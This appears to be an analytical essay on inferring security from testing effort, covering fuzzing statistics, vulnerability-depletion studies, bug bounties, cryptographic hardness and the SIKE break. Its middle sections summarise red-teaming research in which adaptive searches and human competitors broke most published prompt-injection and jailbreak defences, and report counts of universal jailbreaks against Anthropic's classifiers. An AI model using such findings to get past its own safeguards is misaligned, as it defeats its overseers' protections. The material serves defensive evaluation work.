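S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

where the sum runs over all the flaws. The fuzzer will almost certainly miss flaw i when n is far below 1/p_i and almost certainly find it when n is far above. Suppose that a program has ten flaws that turn up about once in a million inputs, ten that turn up once in 10 million, and so on. Every tenfold increase in testing then finds about ten more. A flaw that someone has already found has a fixed p_i, so doubling the inputs per minute halves the time needed to find it again.

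This favors defenders whose attackers use the same tools. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then runs 100 times as many for a month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. By their rule, an attacker would then need 250 million machines to find five more in a month. That estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments, and one of the programs they tested shows why this is risky. When they kept fuzzing LibXML2, a library that reads structured documents, for three months, the fuzzer's progress suddenly sped up before settling into a new steady pattern.

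The same rule makes large totals of testing effort less impressive. If it held for red teams, doubling from 1,000 hours to 2,000 would reveal about as many new weaknesses as doubling from 10 to 20. Böhme and Falk measured only fuzzers, though, and human testers who learn as they work may do better.

### Does scrutiny use up the flaws?

Fuzzing campaigns last hours or weeks, but people examine important software for decades. If they find flaws faster than programmers add new ones, the number of undiscovered flaws should fall. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter looked for this decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority.

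One study took 140 vulnerabilities reported in a software project between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced when each had entered the code. Of these, 87 were already there at the start of the period. Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Finding half of them still took at least 2.6 years.

Ozment and Schechter then fitted seven statistical models to the gaps between reports. Only one fitted acceptably, and it implied that people had found 67.6% of an estimated 129 or so old vulnerabilities, leaving about 42. The estimate depends on that one model and on their choice to count some groups of related flaws as single vulnerabilities, which they admit may exaggerate the trend.

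An earlier paper, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It used a public vulnerability database to study Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no convincing decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. When Rescorla grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even an analysis deliberately biased towards finding depletion gave a half-life of about two and a half years, and the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

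Rescorla concluded from this that publishing a flaw may do more harm than good if there are so many flaws that removing one barely changes what attackers can find. Attackers learn about a published flaw at once, while many users take months to install the repair. Attackers might never have found the flaw if it had stayed secret.

Ozment and Schechter dated flaws more reliably than Rescorla because they used the code's own history, while he inferred when a flaw arose from lists of affected versions. But neither paper measured how much effort went into finding flaws. If fewer people were searching OpenBSD in 2004 than in 1999, reports would have fallen even if the supply of flaws had not shrunk. Reports for Windows could have stayed steady while its supply shrank, if more people were searching. Rescorla's only proxy for effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also what he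 was trying to explain.

Later data mostly support Ozment and Schechter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and collected 263 vulnerabilities. The number per million lines of code fell in almost every release. The number in newly written code fluctuated with no clear improvement, so the gain seems to have come more from repairing old code than from writing better code. Part of the decline may only reflect that people have had less time to find the flaws in recent releases. Half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities had lasted more than 477 days, and a tenth more than seven years.

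### Old flaws in heavily tested code

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD. The flaw was in networking code that OpenBSD added in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's data begin. It therefore went unnoticed for nearly the whole period covered by both OpenBSD studies, and neither study's count could include it.

In the search described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point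 out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

The model also found a vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

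Those five million executions were a poor test because the line fails only under a very unusual condition. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices, usually a handful. The program misbehaves when a frame has 65,536, because one slice's number then matches the value the program uses to mean "no slice here". Inputs with a few slices run the same line correctly every time. Similarly, the OpenBSD flaw needed two separate mistakes and a number far outside its normal range.

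Even millions of such repetitions can miss a flaw. If a line of code fails for exactly one of the roughly 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number, five million executions with random values have only about a 0.12% chance of including that value. With realistic values, which cluster in a small range, the chance may be zero. Keeping inputs that reach new code doesn't guide a fuzzer toward the bad value, because the fuzzer has already reached the line.

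A Good-Turing estimate covers only the method that produced the data, just as the 3/n rule covers only attempts like those already made. The estimate for FFmpeg could therefore have been accurate and still misled people. The fuzzer's next input may have had only a minute chance of breaking FFmpeg, but an attacker who reads the code doesn't draw inputs at random and can build an unusual file that breaks it.

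Carlini and colleagues also ran several models on roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuous fuzzing. They tried about 7,000 entry points once each and graded the worst crash at each on a five-level scale. Two earlier Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced a single crash at the third level and none higher. Mythos Preview reached the top level, complete control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

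Results from software makers also suggest that software contained many more flaws than older methods indicated. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox after an audit with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as a comparable scan with an earlier Claude model had found. Shi and colleagues had counted 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities over nine years, or about 180 a year. In a later update, Anthropic said one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

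None of this refutes Ozment and Schechter's finding that reports declined. People were probably using up the flaws they could find with the tools of the time, while harder ones remained. Rescorla's doubts look stronger than they did in 2006, but his policy advice does not follow from them as easily, because a tool that many people can use makes an attacker more likely to find the same flaw independently. For an AI safeguard, a falling rate of reported jailbreaks may likewise mean only that the current attackers are running out of ideas.

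### What the price of a break can measure

Counts of runs and reports don't measure how hard people tried, so some researchers have proposed measuring security in money. Ozment and Schechter describe Schechter's earlier proposal for an open market in reports of previously undiscovered vulnerabilities. Buyers and sellers would post prices that approximate the labour cost of finding one. If a flaw in one browser sold for $10,000 and a similar flaw in another sold for $100,000, the second browser would probably be harder to break.

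The sale of a vulnerability is fairly direct evidence of what it cost to find, because the seller presumably expected the work to cost less than the price. But the price also depends on demand, and a flaw in a program with a billion users will sell for more than an equally hard-to-find flaw in a program with few users. A further obstacle, which Ozment and Schechter noted in 2006, was that the several organisations already buying vulnerabilities kept their prices secret.

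An unclaimed bug bounty suggests that finding a flaw costs more than the reward only if capable people thought the search was worth their time. Someone who values their time at $100 an hour could justify spending 150 hours to earn a guaranteed $15,000, the maximum reward in Anthropic's first classifier bounty. If they expect only a 20% chance of success, the same reward justifies 30 hours. A flaw that takes 100 hours to find could then go undiscovered, even though finding it would cost $10,000, less than the reward.

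The number of people who try matters at least as much as the size of the reward. If a flaw exists and each participant independently has a 2% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, with five participants and about 98% with 200, even if the advertised reward is a million dollars in both cases. Prize challenges in cryptography are also weak tests when few specialists attempt them.

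A reward may also go unclaimed because someone found a break and sold it to a higher bidder. Even if many capable people tried to win it, an unclaimed reward is evidence only of what finding a break cost at the time. For example, a $20,000 reward for a way to crash OpenBSD remotely might have gone unclaimed for years before 2026, but Mythos Preview then found a way in a search that cost less than the reward.

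## What attacks on AI safeguards have shown

Researchers often test a new defence for a language model against a fixed attack set, a list of attacks that people wrote before the defence existed. This takes little effort, and anyone can compare two defences on the same list. But its writers were trying to beat older systems. The developers of a new defence can also usually read the list, and some train on it or on very similar attacks. A good score may then show only that the defence stops attacks like those in its training data.

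An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack after each failure. Suppose a defence blocks all 1,000 attacks on a list but lets through one rewording in 50. A tester who only replays the list will never get through, while an attacker who keeps rewording will need about 50 tries on average.

Researchers in image recognition ran into this problem years earlier. Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mislabel it, and many papers proposed defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed several published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Carlini later helped run a large study of the same problem in language models.

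### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences published by others. Some defend against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The others defend against prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to turn it against its user. Three add wording to the model's instructions, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate filter, and two rely on a check that attackers supposedly don't know about. Most of the original papers reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

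For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. In all their automated attacks, a program proposes a batch of attempts, scores the results, uses the best to write the next batch, and repeats. The researchers allowed themselves plenty of computing power. They also checked the successes by hand, because an automated search can find attempts that score well without defeating the defence.

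The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which remind the model which instructions to follow, it rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to over 95%. Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which rely on training, failed every time. So did Data Sentinel, whose developers had reported almost no missed attacks. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, let through 71% of attacks.

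The table gives success rates on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
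| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack failed in all 80 AgentDojo cases on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A company could have added any of these filters and truthfully reported a success rate of zero. By the rule of three, 80 failures in a row put the fixed attack's success rate below about 4%, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases.

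A broken defence can still stop some attacks. Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger search would succeed there too, which seems likely, but they did not run one. Some of the protection also made models less useful. With PIGuard, the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from 74% to 39%.

Successful searches were usually short, with a median of 13 to 110 queries depending on the model and the defence. Keeping the defence secret did not help much. MELON, which depends on a hidden check, failed against 76% of attacks from a search given no information about the defence and 95% from one given exact details of how it worked.

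### What human attackers added

The same team held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and participants beat all 40 challenges. In the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare people with the automated search, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

Much of the human advantage probably came from having many people with different ideas. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had only one run, so the result does not show that a typical person beats the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

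The competition also shows that the success rate per attempt can be misleading. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9% of submissions succeeded with no defence, and 24% succeeded when PromptGuard screened the input. Participants did not know whether a defence was running. A filter that can only block text is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference presumably came from who was submitting and what they had already learned. In an open competition, the average success rate may therefore reflect the participants more than the defence.

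### Measuring the gap

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of seven existing defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for the adaptive attacks.

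These figures are not directly comparable, because the team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which it calls a "vulnerable subset". If those 40 cases were easier to attack than the rest, part of the gap comes from the choice of cases. The sample is also small, so a defence that fails in 20 of 40 cases could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

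The adaptive attacks were also much less successful than those in the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues. MELON failed at most half the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 71% to 95% of the time in the 2025 study. This may be because a small model is too weak to carry out what the attacker wants. But adaptive attacks also vary widely in strength, so a defence that withstands one may fail against another.

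In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested defences for agents that use websites on a person's behalf. They planted misleading pop-ups on copies of real sites and let an attacking model revise each one for up to ten rounds. These adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

Adaptation mattered less than that average suggests. Fixed versions of the same pop-ups succeeded about 81% of the time against agents that read a page's code, and 78% against agents that only see the screen. Most of the defences barely reduced the fixed rate, which left little room for adaptation to raise it. The clear exception was SnapGuard, a filter that examines screenshots. Attacks on the code-reading agent with SnapGuard succeeded 15.9% of the time when fixed and 80.6% when adaptive.

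Several of the defences had cut the attack success rate to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups whose malicious purpose was obvious. But a new fixed set defeated most of these defences before anyone adapted the attacks to them. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one filter on their own pop-ups, the attack success rate fell from about 90% to zero, but the filter then raised false alarms on 77% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 39% for the other. The zero success rate also appears to apply only to fixed attacks.

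### The defences that held

A few defences have survived adaptive attacks, but nobody seems to have attacked them as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked the twelve. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secret codes in a model's instructions and had another model try to extract them. The attacking model made ten attempts per round and learned from the results. Each defence that relied on the model to protect itself broke within 300 rounds when used alone. A filter in ordinary application code, which blocked any answer that repeated text from the instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the count for each of the two set-ups that used the filter.)

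There is good reason to expect such a filter to do well, because an attacker's prompt can get a model to ignore a rule but can't change how a program compares two pieces of text. However, this test could hardly have found a failure. The scoring program counted a leak only when the answer contained a secret or other text from the instructions word for word, which is almost exactly what the filter blocks. If the model had reworded or encoded a secret, the answer could have passed the filter, and the scorer would have missed it too.

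The 15,000 failures are therefore almost no evidence about leaks of that kind. The attacking model also had little to learn from, because it learned from the scores and the filter kept them all at zero. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, acknowledge that exact matching misses such leaks and suggest adding a second kind of check.

Progent, another defence outside the model, checks each action an agent tries to take against rules about what is allowed. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). A standard fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Their adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

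The adaptive attack on Progent did worse than the fixed one, so it did not make the test harder. A real attacker would go back to the fixed attack, so its 4.2% success rate is the better estimate of what these attacks can achieve. The team wrote only one adaptive attack, by hand, and concedes that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Attacks on one of the three groups of tasks failed even without Progent, so that group added no information. Progent also cut the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

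He and colleagues built their own defence, which trains a model to check that each action serves the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. This test was broader than Progent's, but the defence's builders also chose and ran the attacks. None of these three defences has faced hundreds of people competing for prizes, so their good results are weak evidence that they are stronger than the twelve that attackers broke.

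For some systems, the design provides a better argument for safety than testing does. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and a few similar defences out of their study. These defences decide on a plan of action before the model reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, the hidden instructions arrive too late to change the plan, so the attack is guaranteed to fail. This argument holds however hard anyone tried to break the defence, but it applies only to what the design covers, and many useful tasks require an agent to act on what it reads. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways for information to leak around its controls.

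### When attacks start to work

Even a well-designed attack needs time to succeed. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, Deep and colleagues' attacking model had fully broken none of the defences. It later fully broke five of them, after 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277 rounds. These defences leaked little or nothing for many rounds, then nearly everything in a single round. A tester who stopped at 200 rounds would have passed two of the five and seen little sign in the scores that they could be broken.

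Attackers also succeed more often when they simply try more times. Narisetty and colleagues quote success rates for adaptive prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, in coding tasks: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate with a hundred attempts would be above 99%. The reported rate was lower, which suggests that some targets were much harder than others.

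### The record of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers have faced several large campaigns, which can help us assess how much hours of human testing reveal. For the first bounty, the company chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and 183 of them were active over two months. Sharma and colleagues counted someone as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could also revise a failed submission once, after learning which answers had been detailed enough.

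Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes and surveys. The company's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate centred on 4,720. The researchers estimated the hours from usage logs and adjusted them using participants' own reports of their time. They warn that this adjustment may make the total too high.

Anyone could enter the public challenge of February 2025, and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. The challenge apparently used an updated version of the classifiers that, unlike the prototype, refused hardly any more ordinary requests than a model without classifiers.

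The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. More people may have tried, because Anthropic's chart shows all 339 passing the first question. Four entrants passed all eight questions. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged that another had come close to one. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

Cunningham and colleagues later tested four more versions. In the table, a serious break is again one that works on more than five of the eight questions.

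| Version | Queries | Serious breaks | Breaks on all eight questions | Time the finders reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| One classifier for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Production version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

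Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the public summary of this work, mentions one universal jailbreak against the first generation but does not give the count of four shown in the table's first row. The zero for the two-stage version covers only the bounty, and experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks.

The production version faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and the company reports that nobody has found a universal jailbreak. That is true only if a universal jailbreak has to work on all eight target questions. A footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper defines it as one that works on a majority of them, and the one serious break was universal by that definition because it worked on at least six.

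The production version also had the lowest rate of serious breaks per query, about a quarter of the rate for separate classifiers. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is based on a single break. If the two versions were equally easy to break per query, the production version would still do this well by chance about 15% of the time.

### From hours to a rate

Hours can replace attempts in the rule of three. Suppose that testers find breaks at a constant rate of λ per hour and that each hour is independent of the others. The probability of finding none in 3,000 hours is then e^(−3,000λ). Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit:

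λ = −ln(0.05) / 3,000 ≈ 1 / 1,000

The first bounty's results therefore imply a rate of at most about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, or about one per 1,600 using the central estimate of 4,720 hours. Attackers spent 1,736 hours on the production version without breaking it on all eight questions, which supports only an upper limit of one per 580 hours. Judged by hours alone, the evidence for the newest system is weaker because people spent less time attacking it.

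Adding the public challenge to the first bounty gives one universal jailbreak in about 6,700 hours. To get a 95% interval, one looks for the rates at which this result would be surprising in either direction:

- If testers expected only 0.0253 breaks in 6,700 hours, the chance of finding at least one would be 2.5%. This gives one break per 265,000 hours.
- If they expected 5.57 breaks, the chance of finding no more than one would be 2.5%. This gives one break per 1,200 hours.

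The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 220, so at 40 hours a week, the expected time to a break could be anywhere from 30 weeks to about 127 years. Here too, the result depends on what counts as a break. If all four entrants who answered every question are counted as breaks, the interval runs from one break per 650 hours to one per 6,100.

### Why pooling is doubtful

This calculation treats all 6,700 hours as interchangeable, but they came from two groups working under different conditions. The first group attacked a prototype that refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, and the second attacked a usable system. To succeed, the first group had to get ten answers on several kinds of weapon, while the second had to get eight on one kind. Anthropic selected the first group partly for experience and let anyone join the second.

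The results don't show whether the two rates were similar. If they were equal, the single universal jailbreak had a 55% chance of being found in the public challenge, which had 55% of the hours. If the public system was ten times as easy to break per hour, the chance was about 92%. It was found there, which is unsurprising either way, so the results are no reason to think pooling is safe.

The assumption of a constant rate is probably worse. Someone who has spent 25 hours on a system knows things that a newcomer doesn't, and is more likely to find a break in the next hour. Suppose a certain break takes one skilled person 30 hours of continuous work. If 3,000 hours of testing are divided equally among 300 skilled people, each spends only ten hours and nobody finds it. If the same total is divided among 30 equally skilled people, each spends 100 hours and could find it.

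Participants in the public challenge worked for an average of about 11 hours each. The four people or teams who fully broke the separate classifiers reported working for an average of 27 hours. A large part of the total hours in the public challenge probably came from people who stopped before they had much chance of succeeding.

The person who broke the production version took 30 hours, but the whole group worked 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure leaves out everyone who searched and failed, so it understates the effort a typical participant would need. The group total includes people with little skill, so it may overstate the effort an expert would need. Estimating an attacker's effort requires the hours each participant worked, including the unsuccessful ones, and some measure of their skill.

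### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute avoids some of these problems by timing its own experts. They took 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to jailbreak another released six months later. Both jailbreaks got the models to comply with most requests, so the experts reached a similar standard each time. Because they succeeded both times, the comparison doesn't leave out any search that ended without a jailbreak.

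But two timings are weak evidence of a trend. If the time to a break were random, with the same chance of success in every minute, a measured ratio of 40 would be consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. The stronger evidence of improvement is that breaking the second system required a new jailbreak, while a publicly known weakness was enough to break the first. Even so, these results don't justify expecting the next system to take 280 hours. Progress has also been uneven across developers and kinds of harm.

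The institute's comparison covers systems from 2024 and 2025. Its 2026 times for Anthropic's Fable 5 cannot be added to it, because they concern hacking requests and the experts were still adapting their methods.

The institute's times also show that crowd hours are very different from expert hours. At the pooled rate of one break per 6,700 hours, someone working for seven hours would have about a 0.1% chance of success, yet the institute's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. The comparison is loose because the systems and standards differ, but the gap is too large to ignore. A few days with such a team may be a better test than thousands of hours from volunteers, although volunteers may try ideas that the team would not.

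Hours of effort are most useful for comparing two systems when the same people attack both with the same tools, access and definition of success. They also help estimate an attack's cost in wages. They are harder to interpret when software carries out much of the attack. The production classifiers received about 114 queries per hour of recorded effort, or one every 32 seconds. That is too fast for someone to read each answer carefully, so some of the queries probably came from programs or were small variations on one another.

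Anthropic's logs also count a five-minute block as working time if a participant used the system during it. They leave out time spent thinking about the problem away from the keyboard, and they count an hour of careful work the same as an hour of pasting in old jailbreaks.

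## What years of failed code-breaking say about hardness assumptions

AI safeguards are only a few years old, so their testing records are short. Cryptographers rely on records of failed attacks that go back decades, because they can't prove that public-key cryptography is secure. Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met agree on a secret while someone listens to everything they send. It needs a mathematical problem that is easy to set but hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from a product 2,048 bits long. RSA, a 1978 scheme still in wide use, depends on the difficulty of recovering them.

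Nobody has proved that factoring such numbers is hard. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Naor (2003) points out in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* that almost every interesting task in cryptography therefore needs a hardness assumption. The main evidence for such an assumption is that people have tried to break it and failed. The mathematician Steven Galbraith calls decades of failed attempts the only reason to trust elliptic curves, which protect much of today's internet traffic (podcast interview, *Hot Cryptanalytic Summer with Steven Galbraith*, Security Cryptography Whatever, 2022).

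### Assumptions that someone could refute

Naor proposed judging an assumption by how easily people would find out that it was false. He states each assumption in the form "no method that runs for at most time t solves a random problem of size n with probability above ε." He then asks whether the assumption's supporters could publish a challenge, a puzzle that someone could solve if the assumption were false and whose solution would be easy to check.

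A challenge to factor a single random product of two primes could fail to expose a false hardness assumption. Suppose the assumption is that at most one product in a million is easy to factor, but one in 500,000 actually is. The assumption is false, yet a random product would almost certainly be hard to factor. Naor proposes publishing a short mathematical rule that defines a huge set of numbers and letting the solver choose which one to factor. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors.

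Naor calls the assumption that factoring is hard efficiently falsifiable because both the challenge and the check stay small. For RSA, which relies on a slightly different assumption, the best challenge he could find was a list of about 1/ε separate problems. Security claims about ciphers such as AES, the standard for encrypting data with a shared key, are harder to falsify. An attacker may choose which messages to see encrypted before attempting a break, so no fixed puzzle captures the attack, and a judge has to run the attacker's program. Some assumptions can't be tested even that way. One holds that anybody who can produce a certain pair of numbers must know a certain secret, and it is unclear how to show that a program doesn't know the secret. Claims about AI safeguards are at best as falsifiable as those about AES, since jailbreakers also adapt to what they see, and someone must decide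 whether an answer was harmful.

It also helps if an assumption makes no mention of the scheme that depends on it, because more people may then try to break it. Naor imagines a cryptographer whose new signature scheme rests on an assumption that is hard to distinguish from "this scheme is secure". Only people interested in that scheme will attack such an assumption, whereas a mathematician who has never heard of RSA may still work on factoring. A new problem also starts with no record of failed attacks, and Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, complain that many security proofs rest on a "menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems".

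Naor's categories leave out the record of failed attempts to break an assumption, as he acknowledges, even though that record is a major reason to adopt one. A good challenge can still start such a record, because it gives people something to attack.

### What partial breaks add

Cryptanalysts can attack a smaller version of a problem and report how far they got. Heninger (2024), in *On Incentives and Cryptanalysis*, gives the computing time for record factorisations in core-years, where one core-year is one processor core running for a year.

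| Size of the number | Year | Core-years | Cost at one cent per core-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1999 | 1 | $90 |
| 768 bits | 2009 | 1,000 | $90,000 |
| 829 bits | 2020 | 2,700 | $240,000 |
| 1,024 bits | not yet done | about 1,000,000 | $90 million |

The last row is an estimate by Emmanuel Thomé, who works on factoring records. He puts the plausible range at 250,000 to two million core-years.

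The distance between the strongest version that anyone has broken and the version in use is the security margin. For RSA it runs from 829 bits to 2,048. The work needed by the number field sieve, the best method known for large numbers, grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to factor. By this formula, a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit one. Faster computers won't close that gap soon.

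A better factoring method could greatly reduce the security margin of 2,048-bit numbers. The constant 1.923 in the current formula for factoring time is the cube root of 64/9. If someone found a method with 32/9 in its place, the constant would fall to 1.526, and Heninger says that 1,024-bit numbers would become easy for academics to factor. The work for a 2,048-bit number would fall by a factor of nearly 20 million, leaving it only about 60 times as hard as a 1,024-bit number is now. The margin is therefore large only while the current formula holds, as it has since the early 1990s.

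Partial breaks show that the attackers are competent, which a record of nothing but failures can't do. Attackers have factored a long series of smaller numbers, and anyone choosing a key size can see how fast the effort required is changing. Ciphers such as AES also allow partial breaks, because they repeat a scrambling step over several rounds and researchers can attack versions with fewer rounds.

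What this kind of evidence can't do is give warning of a sudden jump. The best-known recent jump destroyed a scheme called SIKE.

### Ten good years for SIKE

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so in 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a competition to find replacements. One entry, SIKE, was based on SIDH, a 2011 design by David Jao and Luca De Feo.

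The design uses a vast network of elliptic curves joined by maps called isogenies. Alice and Bob start at the same curve, and each takes a secret walk through the network and publishes the curve where it ends. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at the same curve, which becomes their shared secret. For the repeated walks to end at the same curve, Alice and Bob must each also publish where their secret walk sends a pair of agreed points. An eavesdropper therefore sees these auxiliary points as well as the endpoints, and the attack that later broke the design relied on them.

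In *The Case for SIKE* (2021), Costello answered the usual complaint that SIKE was too new by arguing that a problem should be judged by how long the work required for the best attack has stayed the same, rather than by its age. Most famous problems did badly by this standard in their first decade. Diffie and Hellman proposed the discrete logarithm problem in 1976, and within three years a new algorithm would have broken their original key sizes. In 1988, ten years after McEliece proposed his scheme based on error-correcting codes, an attack cut the work needed to break it by a factor of about 2,000. NTRU, a scheme from 1996, needed larger keys before its designers had published the paper.

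The best general attack on SIKE got no faster between 2011 and 2021. It took about p^(1/4) steps, where p is the large prime that sets the size of the scheme. The one big revision to the attack's estimated difficulty was upward. Analysts pointed out that it would need more memory than the whole world has, so SIKE's designers cut their smallest prime from 503 bits to 434. Costello, who belonged to the SIKE team and admitted to "a strong partisan bias", concluded that the underlying problem was off to a better start than any other he could think of.

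On 30 July 2022, news spread of an attack that Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru describe in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. It broke the 434-bit version in about 62 minutes on one processor core, and the largest version, with a 751-bit prime, in less than 21 hours.

### How the attack worked

In the 434-bit version, Bob's walk has 137 steps with about three choices at each, so there are about 3^137, or 10^65, possible walks. The best earlier attack was much faster than trying them all but still needed more than 10^32 operations.

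Castryck and Decru found a way to test a guess about the beginning of the walk without knowing the rest. They combine two elliptic curves into a two-dimensional object and follow a path that depends on the guess and on Bob's auxiliary points. If the guess is correct, a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 implies that the object splits back into two curves at the end of the path, which almost certainly doesn't happen after a wrong guess.

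An attacker can therefore recover the walk piece by piece. Each piece covers two steps and has nine possibilities, about half of which need testing on average. The whole walk of 137 steps takes about (9/2) × (137/2), or 308, tests. Larger keys add little protection, because the number of tests grows only in proportion to the length of the walk.

Before the break, Costello had described a possible repair, which was to start from a secret random curve instead of the standard one. A user called Doge Protocol opened the thread *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022) on the NIST competition's forum. Jao accepted the break there at once and mentioned this repair, but warned that attacks only ever improve. Eleven days later, another cryptographer reported a two-page paper that claimed to break the repaired version too. Feisty Duck's *The End of SIDH and SIKE* credits Damien Robert with the improvement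 that broke SIDH completely. Nobody had seriously attacked the repair before the scheme needed it, so the lack of known attacks was no evidence that it was secure.

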